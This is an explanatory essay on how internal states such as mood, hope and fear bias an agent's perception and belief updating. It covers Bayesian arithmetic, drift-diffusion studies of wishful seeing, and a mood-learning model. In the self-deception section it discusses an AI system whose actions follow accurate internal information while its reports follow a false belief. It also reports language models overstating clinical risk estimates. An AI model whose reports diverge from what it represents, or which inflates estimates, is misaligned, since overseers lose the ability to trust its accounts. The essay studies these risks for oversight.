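# Internal states that bias an agent's own perception, and the alignment risks they pose

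## How an internal signal can change what an agent perceives

Perception is the step from raw observations to beliefs about the present state of the world. In people and some artificial agents, this step also depends on internal states. A mood, a level of arousal (how activated the agent is, regardless of whether the state is pleasant) or a wish that something be true can affect which evidence the agent looks at and how much that evidence changes its beliefs. Psychologists have studied such effects for decades, often as motivated reasoning. These effects matter for artificial intelligence (AI) because the people who oversee an AI system often have to rely on its account of the world, and these internal states can bias that account.

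Clinical psychologists use a noise at night as a test item: you wake with a start, thinking you heard something, but all is quiet. *Approaching Cognitive Behavior Therapy For Generalized Anxiety Disorder* (Hirsch, Beale and colleagues, 2019) reports that people with generalized anxiety disorder, a condition of persistent and uncontrollable worry, are more likely than others to think of a burglar and less likely to think of the wind. This bias seems to come and go with the anxiety, since people who have recovered mostly answer like everyone else. The bias also adds to the anxiety. Volunteers with the disorder who practised benign interpretations over ten sessions at home were less anxious a month later. In people prone to worry, threatening words attract attention more strongly just after a bout of worrying, so worry makes threats easier to notice, and noticing them gives people more to worry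 about.

### The loop

An agent and its world form a cycle. The agent receives an observation of the world's state, updates its belief, and acts on that belief. The action changes the world, or at least what the agent observes next. An observation rarely shows exactly which state the world is in, since a creak could come from a burglar or the wind. Researchers call this partial observability and usually model it with a partially observed Markov decision process. Allen, Levy and colleagues (2022), in *In the Body's Eye*, distinguish this model from simpler ones by its hidden variables, which are states that the agent cannot observe and has to infer.

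Now put one more quantity, *m*, inside the agent. It might be fear. Two rules describe what it does:

- new belief = f(old belief, observation, *m*)
- new *m* = g(old *m*, new belief)

An internal state variable is a quantity, like *m*, that persists or recurs and affects the agent's processing. The agent's beliefs change *m*, so its past conclusions affect how it processes the next piece of evidence. If *m* never changed, an observer could measure its effect once and correct for it.

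Bayes' rule gives the benchmark for how a belief should change when *m* plays no part. In odds form it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds, before an observation, that a claim is true. The likelihood ratio is how probable the observation is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Multiplying the two gives the odds after the observation. If the odds of a burglar are 1:99 and a creak is four times as likely with a burglar in the house as without one, the odds after a creak are 4:99, or a probability of about 4%. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each observation adds its log likelihood ratio to a running total. How much it should add depends on its precision, which is the reliability the agent assigns to the signal. For someone wearing earplugs, the likelihood ratio of a faint creak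 is close to 1:1, so it should barely change their belief.

Many artificial agents also learn from reward. In reinforcement learning, an agent keeps an estimate of the reward it can expect. After each outcome, it computes the reward prediction error, which is the reward received minus the reward expected, and moves its estimate by some fraction of that error. An agent that expected 5, received 8 and corrects a tenth of the error each time now expects 5.3. If mood alters the 8 before the subtraction, the new estimate will be distorted even though the agent computes the update correctly.

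Active inference, a neuroscience theory associated with Karl Friston, treats perception and action as two ways of making predictions and observations agree. In the podcast episode *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit gives the example of someone who predicts a cup of tea in their hand while the hand is empty. They can remove the error by revising the prediction or by picking up the cup. The theory treats preferences as predictions that evidence does not revise. A body with a fixed prediction of its normal temperature, for example, acts to warm up when it is cold instead of getting used to the cold. Kulveit regards the part about predicting sensory input as fairly uncontroversial in neuroscience and the extension to action as disputed. The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, objected that a picture of a cup might also make the visual prediction come true,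 which is surely not what the person wanted. His objection applies to any agent whose preferences and beliefs have the same form, since such an agent may be able to satisfy its preferences without changing the world.

### Five places where the variable can enter

1. Sampling: which data the agent collects. The frightened listener strains for more creaks and never goes to look at the window. In people, where the eyes point may account for much of what looks like wishful seeing, as *Motivation biases behavior but not perception* found across four experiments.

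2. Weighting: how far a given piece of evidence moves the belief. This amounts to a change in precision, and it can be lopsided. *Belief Bias Identification* (2024) gives good news a weight α and bad news a weight β, both equal to 1 for an agent that follows Bayes' rule. A good-news effect is then α greater than β, and a bad-news effect the reverse.

3. The prior: what the agent believes before the observation arrives. If fear moves the odds of a burglar from 1:99 to 1:9, the same creak leads to 4:9, or 31%, although the listener has handled the creak itself correctly.

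4. The reading of reward: how good or bad an outcome registers, on a scale that psychologists call valence. A low mood can make a decent outcome register as a poor one, and the agent then learns that the place or the action that produced it is worth little.

5. Reporting: how sure the agent must be before it says or does something. Here the belief may be perfectly accurate. Only the threshold has moved, and the listener shouts "burglar" at 10% where a calmer person would wait for 50%.

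All but the fourth can produce the same shout, so they can look identical from outside. The standard tool for distinguishing them is signal detection theory, which separates an observer's sensitivity (how well they can tell two stimuli apart) from their criterion (how much evidence they need before choosing one answer over the other). Locke and Robinson (2021), in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, point out that the best criterion depends both on how common each stimulus is and on how bad each kind of error is, and that the two effects add. A shifted criterion could therefore reflect either a fearful prior or a cautious threshold, and telling them apart takes further measurements, such as asking for a probability or changing the payoffs. This is the difference between a perceptual bias, which affects how the agent processes the evidence and means that it is wrong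 about the world, and a response bias, which affects only what it reports.

### What a small tilt does to balanced evidence

Suppose an agent starts at even odds on a claim it would like to be true. It then sees ten pairs of observations. In each pair, one observation favours the claim by 3:1 and the other counts against it by 3:1. Under Bayes' rule, each pair multiplies the odds by three and divides them by three, so the agent ends at even odds.

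If the agent instead multiplies the log-odds of welcome evidence by 1.2 and those of unwelcome evidence by 0.8, each pair adds 1.2 log 3 − 0.8 log 3 = 0.4 log 3 to the total. Ten pairs add 4 log 3, which brings the agent to odds of 3⁴:1, or 81:1, in favour. It is then almost 99% sure of something on which its evidence is evenly divided. Ten more balanced pairs take it to 6,561:1. The error would be hard to notice in a single step, since the agent reads each welcome 3:1 observation as about 3.7:1 and each unwelcome one as about 2.4:1. The bias comes from the difference between the two weights, so an agent that weighted all evidence at 0.8 would learn slowly but still end at even odds.

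How often people weight evidence this way is an open question. *Managing Self-Confidence* found the lopsided pattern when people received feedback on their own abilities, but *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (Thaler, 2020) found no effect for good news about matters such as cancer survival rates.

A motive can also enter an agent's belief update as a separate term. In the model of *The Fake News Effect* (2020), agents update "as if they receive an additional signal" in favour of what they want to believe. A closely related model, which the paper mentions, puts the motive into the prior. The two models are hard to tell apart after a single update, but they diverge sharply over many. For example, a motive that favours a belief by 1.5:1 will normally be swamped by twenty observations if it enters only through the prior, but if it is added again with every observation,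 its combined weight after twenty is more than 3,000:1. The effect of an internal variable that biases an agent therefore depends heavily on whether it acts once or at every step.

### When the tilt is legitimate

An internal state can be a good reason to change a belief, because it may carry information. A person's fear can respond to cues that they have not consciously registered. If fear is twice as common on nights with a burglar as on nights without one, then feeling afraid is 2:1 evidence of a burglar, and by Bayes' rule the listener should use it. But the same evidence should count only once. If the creak caused the fear, then the fear adds no information beyond the creak, and a listener who multiplies the odds by four for the creak and by two for the fear has counted one noise twice. A variable that depends on the agent's own past beliefs makes this error easy, because much of the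 information it carries is already reflected in the current belief.

Limited attention is another good reason for an internal signal to affect perception. Nobody can follow every sound in a house, so it makes sense to listen hardest where a mistake would do the most harm. Arousal may even improve perception. *Acute threat enhances perceptual sensitivity without affecting the decision criterion* reports that people detected targets slightly better under threat of an electric shock than when they were safe. Directing attention by stakes changes what an agent knows about, but it need not distort the agent's conclusions if the agent allows for how it chose its data. For example, someone who listens only for creaks will hear creaks, and should give them less weight as evidence.

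Stakes also justify moving the reporting threshold, but not the probability estimate. If missing a burglar is nine times as bad as getting up for nothing, the listener should get up whenever the probability exceeds 10%. Language models that assess patients may instead be shifting their estimates. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) compared how far models moved their risk estimates on worsening evidence and on matched improving evidence. Worsening evidence moved them further at every strength, by 4.78 percentage points for subtle changes and 19.65 for strong ones, and the asymmetry remained after a correction for how much room each estimate had to rise or fall. Caution about illness is a good reason to order a test at a lower probability, but not to overstate the probability, because a doctor who adds their own margin of safety to the model's estimate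 then applies caution twice. The study measured only the models' estimates, so it doesn't show whether an internal state resembling worry lies behind them.

A more ambitious defence holds that biased updating can be the right response to the costs of changing one's mind. Hyland and Albarracin (2025), in *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds*, count among those costs mental effort, lost status and trouble with one's own group. In their model an agent picks the belief that maximises

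belief utility − λ × (distance from the old belief to the new one)

where λ sets the price of changing. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Belief utility has two parts: how pleasant the belief is to hold, and how well it explains the data, with a weight α on explaining the data. For a yes-or-no claim that the agent values by an amount *u*, the best belief works out as

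log posterior odds = log prior odds + (α/λ) × log likelihood ratio + *u*/λ

When *u* is zero and α equals λ, this is Bayes' rule. Otherwise, the evidence has a weight other than 1, and the wish adds its own term. Two simulated agents with the same prior and evidence but opposite wishes reached different beliefs, and the gap was widest where λ or α was small.

The argument shows that an agent can do well by its own standards with inaccurate beliefs, and Hyland and Albarracin grant that a belief can be useful without being true. This is a problem for anyone who relies on the agent's beliefs. An AI system's overseer gets none of the comfort that a pleasant belief might bring the system, but bears the consequences if the belief is false. For the overseer's purposes, the variable biases a belief when it moves the belief further than the information the variable carries would warrant.

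### Entrenchment

A biased agent may still reach the truth. In the worse case, entrenchment, an error persists or grows because the agent's own processing keeps evidence from correcting it. Suppose the agent with weights of 1.2 and 0.8 favours a false claim and receives a long run of independent signals. If each signal has a 75% chance of being correct, unwelcome signals outnumber welcome ones by three to one. That is enough to overcome the weights, and the agent moves toward the truth at about 60% of the speed that Bayes' rule would allow. If each signal has only a 55% chance of being correct, the welcome minority outweighs the unwelcome majority, and the agent grows more certain of the false claim without limit. The boundary for these weights is an accuracy of 60%, and in general it is the welcome weight divided by the sum of the two.

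Outright misreading has a similar effect. In an experiment in *How much do we learn?* (Aydogan, Baillon and colleagues, 2025), people misread 19% of the signals that contradicted their prior beliefs. If each misread signal counts as support for the prior belief, a wrong belief survives any number of signals that are each correct less than about 62% of the time.

The loop can change how accurate signals must be to dislodge a false belief. If growing confidence improves the agent's mood, and the better mood pushes the weights to 1.3 and 0.7, the required accuracy rises to 65%, so an error becomes harder to correct the longer it lasts. A loop with the opposite sign, in which confidence makes the agent more receptive to bad news, would bring the weights back together. Sampling can entrench an error even when the agent reads every signal correctly. For example, the listener who hides under the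 blankets every night never learns that the noise was the wind.

Overseers usually correct a mistaken system by giving it more evidence. Below the boundary, more evidence of the same quality makes the mistake worse. Clearer evidence or a change to the weights can still correct the belief, but an overseer has to know that it is entrenched before trying either.

### Self-deception

Whether any of this counts as self-deception depends on how we define the term. Philosophers traditionally modelled self-deception on one person deceiving another, which creates two puzzles that Mele (1998) describes in *Real Self-Deception*. If a deceiver must know the truth, a self-deceiver has to believe a claim and its denial at the same time. And if deception must be intentional, a self-deceiver has to carry out a plan that would seem to work only on someone unaware of it.

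Intentionalist accounts of self-deception keep the model but divide the mind, some of them over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) gives the example of an official who destroys records of wrongdoing and plants false ones, expecting to forget, and who sincerely believes the planted evidence a year later. Donald Davidson instead divided the mind at a single moment. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception* describes his view that a person can believe a claim and also believe its denial, as long as the two beliefs are kept separate and the person never considers them together.

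Mele's own account is deflationary, meaning that it explains self-deception without hidden plans or divided minds. A desire can bias how a person handles evidence without the person intending anything of the sort. They may fail to see that a fact counts against what they want, or even take it as support, as when Sid decides that Roz is playing hard to get because she refuses to date him. They may keep their attention off unpleasant evidence, or go looking only for the pleasant kind. These are failures of weighting and sampling. Mele proposes four conditions that together suffice for someone to enter self-deception in acquiring a belief:

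- the belief is false;
- the person treats relevant data in a motivationally biased way;
- that treatment causes the belief, in the ordinary way and not by some freak route;
- the data the person has support the opposite belief better.

A simple agent can meet all four conditions. Suppose the agent with weights of 1.2 and 0.8 receives ten observations for the claim it prefers and fourteen against, each worth 3:1. Bayes' rule puts the odds at 81:1 against the claim, but the agent arrives at about 2.4:1 in favour. If the claim is false and the weights come from the agent's preference, the agent has deceived itself in Mele's sense without ever having represented the claim as false.

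Critics object that this deflationary account leaves out the tension in self-deception. A student who insists that she is doing well in biology, yet dreads opening her test results, seems to know otherwise. Mele replies that a suspicion would explain the dread as well as hidden knowledge would, and he later added a condition that the person consciously believes there is a significant chance of being wrong. Lynch (2012), in *On the “Tension” Inherent in Self-Deception*, argues that the deflationary account handles such tension better if it is framed in terms of unwarranted degrees of conviction. That version suits artificial agents, many of which hold probabilities rather than all-or-nothing beliefs. Another criticism is that someone who knowingly ignores evidence is wilfully ignorant, not self-deceived. An agent with an accurate record of the weights it gave to evidence would be in a similar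 position, and could undo the bias by dividing each piece of evidence by its weight.

The psychologists Ruben Gur and Harold Sackheim set a much stricter condition, that a self-deceiver must hold two contradictory beliefs at once, with a motive keeping one of them out of awareness. They cited people who failed to recognise recordings of their own voice even though their skin responded as if they had. Mele doubts that a skin response amounts to a belief, and notes that other researchers got similar responses to the voices of acquaintances. *Self-Deception* (Van Leeuwen, 2013) takes a position between the two, requiring only that the self-deceiver be aware at some level of information that would lead to the correct belief.

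Two senses of self-deception are enough for comparing agents. In the weak sense, it is a false belief kept because of a motive. In the strong sense, the agent also holds the accurate information. An artificial agent might hold it as a value in memory or a pattern of internal activity that represents the fact correctly, while its reports follow the false belief. The motive can be fear rather than a wish for the belief to be true. Philosophers call this "twisted" self-deception, and the frightened listener who becomes convinced of a burglar may be an example. According to Mele, wrongly believing that the house is safe may seem so much worse than a false alarm that the listener needs very little evidence to believe there is a burglar.

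An overseer deciding whether to trust an AI system has to treat weak and strong self-deception differently. A test for lying compares what the system believes with what it reports, and in weak self-deception the two match. The system can pass every honesty test and still be wrong, so the overseer has to check its beliefs against the world or examine how it weighs evidence. In strong self-deception, a probe of the system's internals might recover the accurate information. The danger is that this information might guide the system's actions while the false belief guides what it tells people. The biologist Robert Trivers proposed that human self-deception evolved because people who do not consciously know they are deceiving others show fewer signs of it. Mele comments that an unconscious true belief would not help the deceiver and might give the deception away. If the same holds for artificial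 systems, strong self-deception is easier to catch than weak self-deception.

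## An experiment on wishful seeing in people

When people report seeing what they hoped to see, the hope may have changed what they saw or only what they said. Psychologists have argued over this since 1947, when Jerome Bruner and Cecile Goodman reported that children judged coins to be larger than cardboard discs of the same size, and that poor children judged the coins larger than rich children did. In 2006 Emily Balcetis and David Dunning tested the idea again with a drawing that can look like either a seal or a donkey. They told participants that the type of animal shown, farm animal or sea creature, would decide whether they got something pleasant or unpleasant to eat afterwards. Most participants reported the animal that went with the pleasant food, but they had a reason to do so whatever they saw, since the answer might get them that food.

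Leong, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying motivated seeing*, designed an experiment in which participants hoped to see one thing but earned the most money by reporting accurately.

### Faces, scenes and bets

Thirty people in a brain scanner looked at 160 grey images, each of which blended a photograph of a face with a photograph of a scene. They had four seconds to decide whether each image contained more face or more scene, and they earned ten cents for each correct answer. In every set of 40 images, 22 were close to even blends, between 45% and 55% scene.

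To make people want a particular answer, the researchers showed them a bet before each image. On half the trials, a supposed teammate bet that the next image would contain more face than scene, or the reverse. The participant won 40 cents if the bet came true and lost 40 cents if it didn't. The payout depended on the image's actual make-up, not on the participant's answer. The researchers explained that the teammate had not seen the image, so the bet carried no information, and they arranged for half the bets to come true. The bet could therefore make a participant hope for a scene without giving them a reason to answer "scene".

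On the other trials, an opponent made the bet, and the participant won when the opponent lost. These trials tested the rival explanation that simply reading the word "scene" makes people more likely to see one. When an opponent bets on a scene, the participant reads the same word but hopes for a face.

People leaned toward the category they hoped for in both conditions. They answered "scene" more often after a teammate had bet on a scene, and less often after an opponent had. The size of the bias varied widely, and people with more of it earned less. According to a line the researchers fitted to the earnings, someone with no bias made about $11.29 and someone with the average bias made about 25 cents less, equivalent to two or three extra mistakes over the whole experiment. The strongly biased participants were no worse than the others at telling faces from scenes, so poor eyesight or inattention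 doesn't explain their mistakes. Another 28 people, who did the task without a scanner, showed the same bias and a similar loss of earnings.

### How the timing of answers separates two biases

The speed of people's answers can help show whether the hope changed what they saw or how they answered, which counting the answers can't do. The drift-diffusion model, a standard model of quick decisions between two options, treats a decision as a running total of noisy evidence. The total starts somewhere between two boundaries, one for "scene" and one for "face", and moves up or down as evidence comes in. When it reaches a boundary, the person gives that answer. The drift rate is the average speed at which the total moves toward one side. A clear picture of a scene produces a strong drift toward "scene", while an even blend produces no drift, so the answer depends on noise.

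Hope could move the starting point closer to the wished-for boundary, so that the person needs less evidence to give that answer. It could also change the drift rate, so that the total moves toward that boundary faster than the picture warrants. Leong and colleagues treat the first effect as a response bias and the second as a perceptual bias.

The arithmetic is simple for an evenly blended image. Set the noise to 1 and let the boundaries be a distance *a* apart. If the total starts at a height *s* above the unwelcome boundary and has no drift, then

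chance of the wishful answer = *s*/*a*

If the total instead starts in the middle and drifts toward the wish at a rate *v*, then

chance of the wishful answer = 1/(1 + e^(−*va*))

With boundaries 2 apart, the middle is at 1. A start at 1.2 gives 1.2/2, or 60% wishful answers, and a drift of 0.2 also gives 60%, so counting answers can't distinguish the two biases. If the person becomes more careful and waits for more evidence, the boundaries in the model move further apart. With boundaries 4 apart, the person takes about four times as long to decide. The same shift of 0.2 in the starting point now gives 2.2/4, or 55%, while the same drift gives 69%.

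| Distance between boundaries | Start shifted by 0.2 | Drift of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 60% |
| 4 | 55% | 69% |
| 8 | 53% | 83% |

A bias in the starting point matters less as evidence accumulates, because it is added only once, while a bias in the drift matters more, because it is added at every moment. Similarly, more observations weaken the effect of a motive that influences a belief only through the prior, but strengthen the effect of one that influences it again with each observation.

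Real pictures usually contain some evidence. Taking longer to decide then reduces wishful errors if the evidence is stronger than the bias, but can increase them if it is weaker. Suppose the evidence contributes a drift of 0.5 away from the wished-for answer and hope contributes 0.2 toward it. The total drift is 0.3 away from that answer, and moving the boundaries from 2 to 4 apart, which slows the decision, reduces wishful errors from 35% to 23%. If the evidence contributes only 0.1, the total drift is 0.1 toward the wished-for answer, and the same change in the boundaries raises the errors from 55% to 60%.

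In the experiment, the researchers compared fast and slow answers. A shifted starting point mainly affects fast answers and has almost no effect on the slowest, while a biased drift affects both. The bias was strongest among the fastest fifth of answers and weaker, but still present, among the slowest fifth. This pattern suggests that both biases were present, and the best-fitting model included both. The drift seems to have mattered more. For an even blend, the fitted shift in the starting point alone gives 51% wishful answers, the fitted drift alone gives 55%, and the two together give 57%.

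The labels "response bias" and "perceptual bias" go beyond what the model can establish. Moving the starting point nearer to a boundary is mathematically the same as moving the boundary nearer to the starting point, so a shifted starting point could reflect either a hopeful prior belief or a willingness to give that answer on less evidence. The drift rate is ambiguous too. If a person became more ready to answer "scene" during the four seconds, the data would look as though evidence for a scene were arriving faster. Leong and colleagues acknowledge this, and they used the brain scans to look for a change in visual processing itself.

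### What the brain scans add

After the main task, participants looked at clear images of faces and scenes while the researchers recorded activity in visual areas that respond differently to the two. The researchers used these recordings to train a classifier, a program that learns to sort patterns, and then applied it to activity from the blended images. The classifier gave a higher probability of a scene when the participant hoped for a scene. The average effect only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.040), and it came from the more biased half of the participants. Across all 30 people, those with larger shifts in visual activity also gave more biased answers (correlation 0.69).

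On trials where people went on to give the wishful answer, activity in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in anticipating reward, was already higher two seconds before the image appeared. People who showed more of this extra activity had a larger shift in the starting point, but not in the drift. In the visual areas, the drift bias predicted activity better than the starting-point bias did. The review *A neurocomputational account of motivated seeing* draws on such findings to argue that motivation affects perception and action through separate brain systems.

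The separation is somewhat uncertain because it rests on differences among 30 people. In the visual areas, the coefficient was 0.26 for the starting point and 0.49 for the drift, but the margin of error around the 0.49 runs from 0.17 to 0.82. That range includes 0.26, so the starting point may matter there as well.

### Arousal

Leong, Dziembaj and D'Esposito (2021), in *Pupil-Linked Arousal Biases Evidence Accumulation Toward Desirable Percepts During Perceptual Decision-Making*, tested whether arousal makes the bias stronger. They measured the pupils of 38 people, since pupils widen with arousal. Participants sorted blended images in blocks of 25 and earned five cents per correct answer. In some blocks they would win a $3 bonus if most of the images were faces, in others if most were scenes, and in the rest there was no bonus. As before, participants leaned toward the category they hoped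 for, though their answers had no effect on the bonus.

When people's pupils widened more during a decision, they were more likely to give the wishful answer and less likely to be correct. In the model, wider pupils were linked to a stronger bias in the drift but had no clear link to the starting point. The researchers suggest that arousal releases norepinephrine, a chemical messenger that makes active neurons more active and inhibited ones less active. If a person's attention already favours the features they hope to see, arousal would strengthen that bias. Earlier experiments had linked wider pupils to less bias, but the participants had no reason to prefer either answer, so arousal may just have made them more sensitive to the stimulus.

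The study measured arousal without manipulating it, so arousal may not have caused the bias. People may instead have become aroused because they saw the category they hoped for. In the scanner study, the accumbens activity came before the image, so it could not be a reaction to it. The pupil study can't rule out a reaction in this way, because pupil size before the image was not linked to the bias. If arousal strengthens the bias and welcome evidence also raises arousal, the two would form a loop within a single decision, but the experiment can't show whether this happens.

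The balance between the two biases also differed between the studies. In the scanner study, a model with only a biased drift fitted almost as well as the full model. In the pupil study, a model with only a biased starting point fitted almost as well as the full model, and the estimated drift bias was barely distinguishable from zero. Hope biased people's answers in both experiments, but the estimates of how much of that bias lay in the processing of evidence differed.

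### Needing less evidence for good news

Hope has a similar effect even when the objects are easy to see. In *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation*, Gesiarz, Cahill and Sharot (2019) had 84 people watch telephones and televisions pass along a conveyor belt. Participants had to judge whether they were in a telephone factory, which made mostly telephones, or a television factory, which made mostly televisions. They could watch for as long as they liked before answering. Each participant had "invested" in one type of factory, and gained points for being in it and lost points for being in the other. As in the face and scene experiments, the answer did not affect these gains and losses, and accuracy earned a separate reward.

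Participants watched fewer items before concluding they were in the factory they wanted, and they needed a smaller share of the items to support that conclusion. They mistook 31% of unwelcome factories for welcome ones and 25% of welcome factories for unwelcome ones. A second sample of 92 people showed the same pattern. Welcome and unwelcome answers were about equally likely to be correct, so comparing only their accuracy would not have revealed the bias.

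The best model again had both a shifted starting point and a biased drift. The drift bias appeared in 87% of participants and the shifted start in 62%. Gesiarz and colleagues point out that a shifted start alone would produce hasty errors that further evidence could correct, whereas a biased drift can make the error grow as evidence comes in.

Every item on the belt was plainly a telephone or a television, so the biased drift probably reflects how much weight people gave to each item rather than how it looked to them. A biased drift in the scanner study's face and scene task could have the same cause.

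In *Under Threat, Weaker Evidence Is Required to Reach Undesirable Conclusions*, people who played the factory game under threat needed less evidence than a control group to conclude that they were in the unwelcome factory. Threat didn't change how much evidence they needed for the welcome conclusion. Arousal therefore doesn't always bias people towards good news, and its effect may depend on whether the person is excited or afraid.

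### The objection that desire never reaches perception

In *Cognition does not affect perception*, Firestone and Scholl (2016) argue that none of the hundreds of studies in this field shows a desire, belief or emotion changing what people see. They count more than 175 papers since 1995 that reported such effects. They attribute the results to a handful of recurring mistakes, several of which apply to wishful seeing.

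One mistake is to confuse perception with memory or judgement. When other researchers repeated the work on coins, they found the size effect only when people judged the coins from memory. Another mistake is to overlook people's strategies. In one experiment, people threw a beanbag at a gift card, and the closest throw won it. They threw short when the card was worth $25 but not when it was worth nothing, and the researchers concluded that desirable objects look closer. But a sensible player might throw short to allow for a bounce. People threw further when a later team asked them to hit the card itself.

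Firestone and Scholl also propose a test named after the painter El Greco. Some people once thought he painted elongated figures because an eye defect stretched everything he saw, but the defect would have stretched his view of the canvas too, and the two distortions would have cancelled out. Firestone and Scholl applied the same reasoning to a report that thinking about one's unethical actions makes a room look darker. They had people match the room's brightness to grey patches. If everything had looked darker, the patches would have too, and the effect should have vanished. It remained, so it could not have been a change in how things looked.

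Firestone and Scholl's objection about attention is the hardest to answer. A person can often make an ambiguous drawing switch from one form to another by attending to a different part of it. They compare this to closing one's eyes, which changes what reaches the visual system but not how the system works. They criticise Balcetis and Dunning's 2006 study for not measuring attention.

The scanner study answers some of these objections. Memory is an unlikely explanation, because the image stayed on the screen while people answered. The bonus didn't depend on the answer, so participants couldn't earn more by leaning toward what they wished to see. But a participant could still lean that way to please the experimenter, with little penalty, because an honest guess on a nearly even blend is wrong about half the time anyway.

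The scans make it harder to dismiss the whole effect as a bias in reporting. But Firestone and Scholl note that parts of the visual cortex are also involved in imagery, memory and reward processing, so activity there need not mean that the picture looked different. The scans also don't rule out a role for attention. Brain regions that direct attention were more active when people gave wishful answers, and Leong and colleagues themselves suggest that shifts of attention may produce part of the bias.

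### Where people look

The most recent challenge is *Motivation biases behavior but not perception* (April 2026). In one of its experiments, 20 people followed two moving dots with their eyes and reported which was faster. The eyes tend to follow a dot at the speed the person perceives, so eye movements measure perception independently of the report. When one answer paid more than the other, people's reports shifted toward it but their eye movements didn't.

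This is good evidence of a response bias but weak evidence about the scanner study, because the payments worked differently. Participants earned ten cents for correctly naming one dot as faster and one cent for correctly naming the other. To earn the most, they should have named the ten-cent dot unless they thought it had less than a one-in-eleven chance of being faster. Leong and colleagues had already argued that such payments lead people to change their answers strategically without changing what they perceive.

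The experiments on ambiguous pictures are more damaging. When people looked at blends of faces and houses, their gaze moved toward the eyes of the face shortly before they reported that the face had become dominant. The researchers then controlled where 24 people looked. The face and house seemed equally strong when the image was 43% face if people fixated between the eyes, and 49% face if they fixated on a feature of the house. Fixation had a similar effect on several classic ambiguous drawings, although the effect was not statistically significant for the seal and donkey.

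These experiments show that gaze can produce the kind of bias Leong and colleagues found, but not that it did, because nobody in them had a stake in seeing a face or a house. The scanner study left people free to move their eyes for four seconds, and looking at the eyes of a face would probably also increase face-related brain activity. A direct test would keep Leong and colleagues' bets but have people hold their gaze still. Kim, Liu and Leong reported in 2025 that desirability also biases perceptual decisions when the possible outcomes are unpleasant, so the effect on people's answers looks robust even though its cause is disputed.

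Part of the dispute is about what "perception" means. Firestone and Scholl use it to mean visual processing and the experience it produces. The broader definition also includes the beliefs people form from what they see. Under that definition, a person who gives too much weight to welcome evidence has a perceptual bias even if everything looks normal to them. A person who looks only at the welcome part of a picture has a sampling bias, and may end up with the same false belief.

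### Entrenchment and self-deception

None of these experiments tested whether errors become entrenched. People started over with each new image or factory, so a mistake on one trial had little chance to affect the next. Outside the laboratory, people often return to the same question with their earlier conclusion in mind. Entrenchment could begin with the biased drift, which can outweigh weak evidence for as long as a decision lasts.

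Some of the mistakes may count as self-deception in the weak sense. Someone comes close to meeting Mele's conditions if hope makes them misjudge the evidence and sincerely believe that a mostly-face image is mostly scene. Someone who only guesses the answer they hope for does not, because they may have no firm belief about the image.

The evidence is weaker for strong self-deception, in which the person also holds the accurate information. In the scanner study, visual activity shifted in the same direction as the answers, which gives no sign that people also held the accurate information. In the experiment with moving dots, people's eyes followed the true speeds while their reports did not. But the payments gave them a good reason to report the better-paid dot when they were unsure, so they may have done so knowingly rather than deceived themselves.

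## A mood variable that changes how rewards register

Moods can last longer than the hopes in the experiments on wishful seeing. A good surprise can put someone in a good mood, which may make later events seem better than they are. Those events would then be more likely to come as good surprises too, which would strengthen the mood. Eldar and Niv (2015), in *Interaction between emotional state and learning underlies mood instability*, built this loop into a simple reinforcement learner and tested part of it on people. The learner always receives the correct reward, but its mood changes the size of the reward it registers.

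### The model

The learner tries to work out how much reward to expect from something it encounters repeatedly, such as a slot machine. After each outcome, it applies five equations:

- δ = r_perceived − v
- r_perceived = r · f^m
- h = h + η_h(δ − h)
- m = tanh h
- v = v + η_v δ

The actual reward is *r*, the reward as the learner perceives it is r_perceived, and the reward it expects is *v*. The prediction error, δ, compares the expected reward with the perceived one, not the actual one. A running average of recent prediction errors is kept in *h*, and the function tanh squeezes *h* into the range from −1 (very bad) to 1 (very good) to give the mood, *m*. The rates η_h and η_v lie between 0 and 1 and set how quickly *h* and *v* change. In the third and fifth equations, the new value on the left replaces the old one on the right.

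The remaining symbol, *f*, sets how mood affects perceived reward. If *f* is 1, mood has no effect, because 1 to any power is 1. If *f* is above 1, rewards seem larger in a good mood and smaller in a bad one. If *f* is between 0 and 1, the effect reverses, as when a dime on the pavement means little to someone who has just won the lottery.

Suppose the actual reward is always 10 and *f* is 1.5. At a mood of +0.5, the reward registers as 10 × 1.5^0.5, or about 12.2. If the good mood lasts, the learner comes to expect 12.2. The reward then stops being a surprise, so mood drifts back to zero. The reward now registers as 10, which is 2.2 less than the learner expects, and the disappointment lowers its mood. At −0.5, the reward registers as about 8.2, which is even more disappointing. The learner's expectation then falls, eventually to below 10, and once its mood recovers, a reward of 10 is a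 pleasant surprise. The cycle can then repeat, even though the actual reward never changes.

### When the loop settles and when it swings

Eldar and Niv simulated a learner that received a reward of 10 every time, with both rates set to 0.1. With *f* at or below 1, the learner came to expect 10 and its mood returned to neutral. With *f* at 1.2, its expectation and mood kept swinging. Their mathematical analysis puts the boundary at

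f = e^((1/r)(1 + η_v/η_h))

Above this value, the swings never die out. Taking logarithms makes the condition for endless swings easier to interpret:

r × ln f > 1 + η_v/η_h

The left side is how strongly a small change in mood affects the perceived reward. On the right side, the 1 comes from mood fading by itself, and the ratio of the rates comes from the expectation catching up with the perceived reward. Both effects damp the loop, so a learner whose expectation adjusts quickly compared with its mood can tolerate a larger *f*. The table gives the boundary for several cases.

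| Actual reward | Expectation adjusts a third as fast as mood | Equally fast | Three times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.79 | 7.39 | 54.6 |
| 10 | 1.14 | 1.22 | 1.49 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.04 |

The simulated *f* of 1.2 is slightly below its boundary of 1.22, so swings should eventually die out. But small swings shrink by less than 1% per round, so they remain visible for hundreds of rounds. Close to the boundary, a full cycle takes about 2π/√(η_v η_h) rounds, which is 63 with these rates. Halving both rates doubles its length.

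The boundary also depends heavily on the size of the reward. Eldar and Niv made mood a multiplier so that it would affect large and small rewards in proportion, but mood itself depends on the raw size of the prediction errors. A learner that expects nothing and receives 10 goes from a neutral mood to 0.76 in one step. If we measure the same reward in a unit ten times as large, so that it counts as 1, the learner's mood rises only to 0.1. So switching the unit from dollars to cents might make a stable learner unstable, even with the same *f*.

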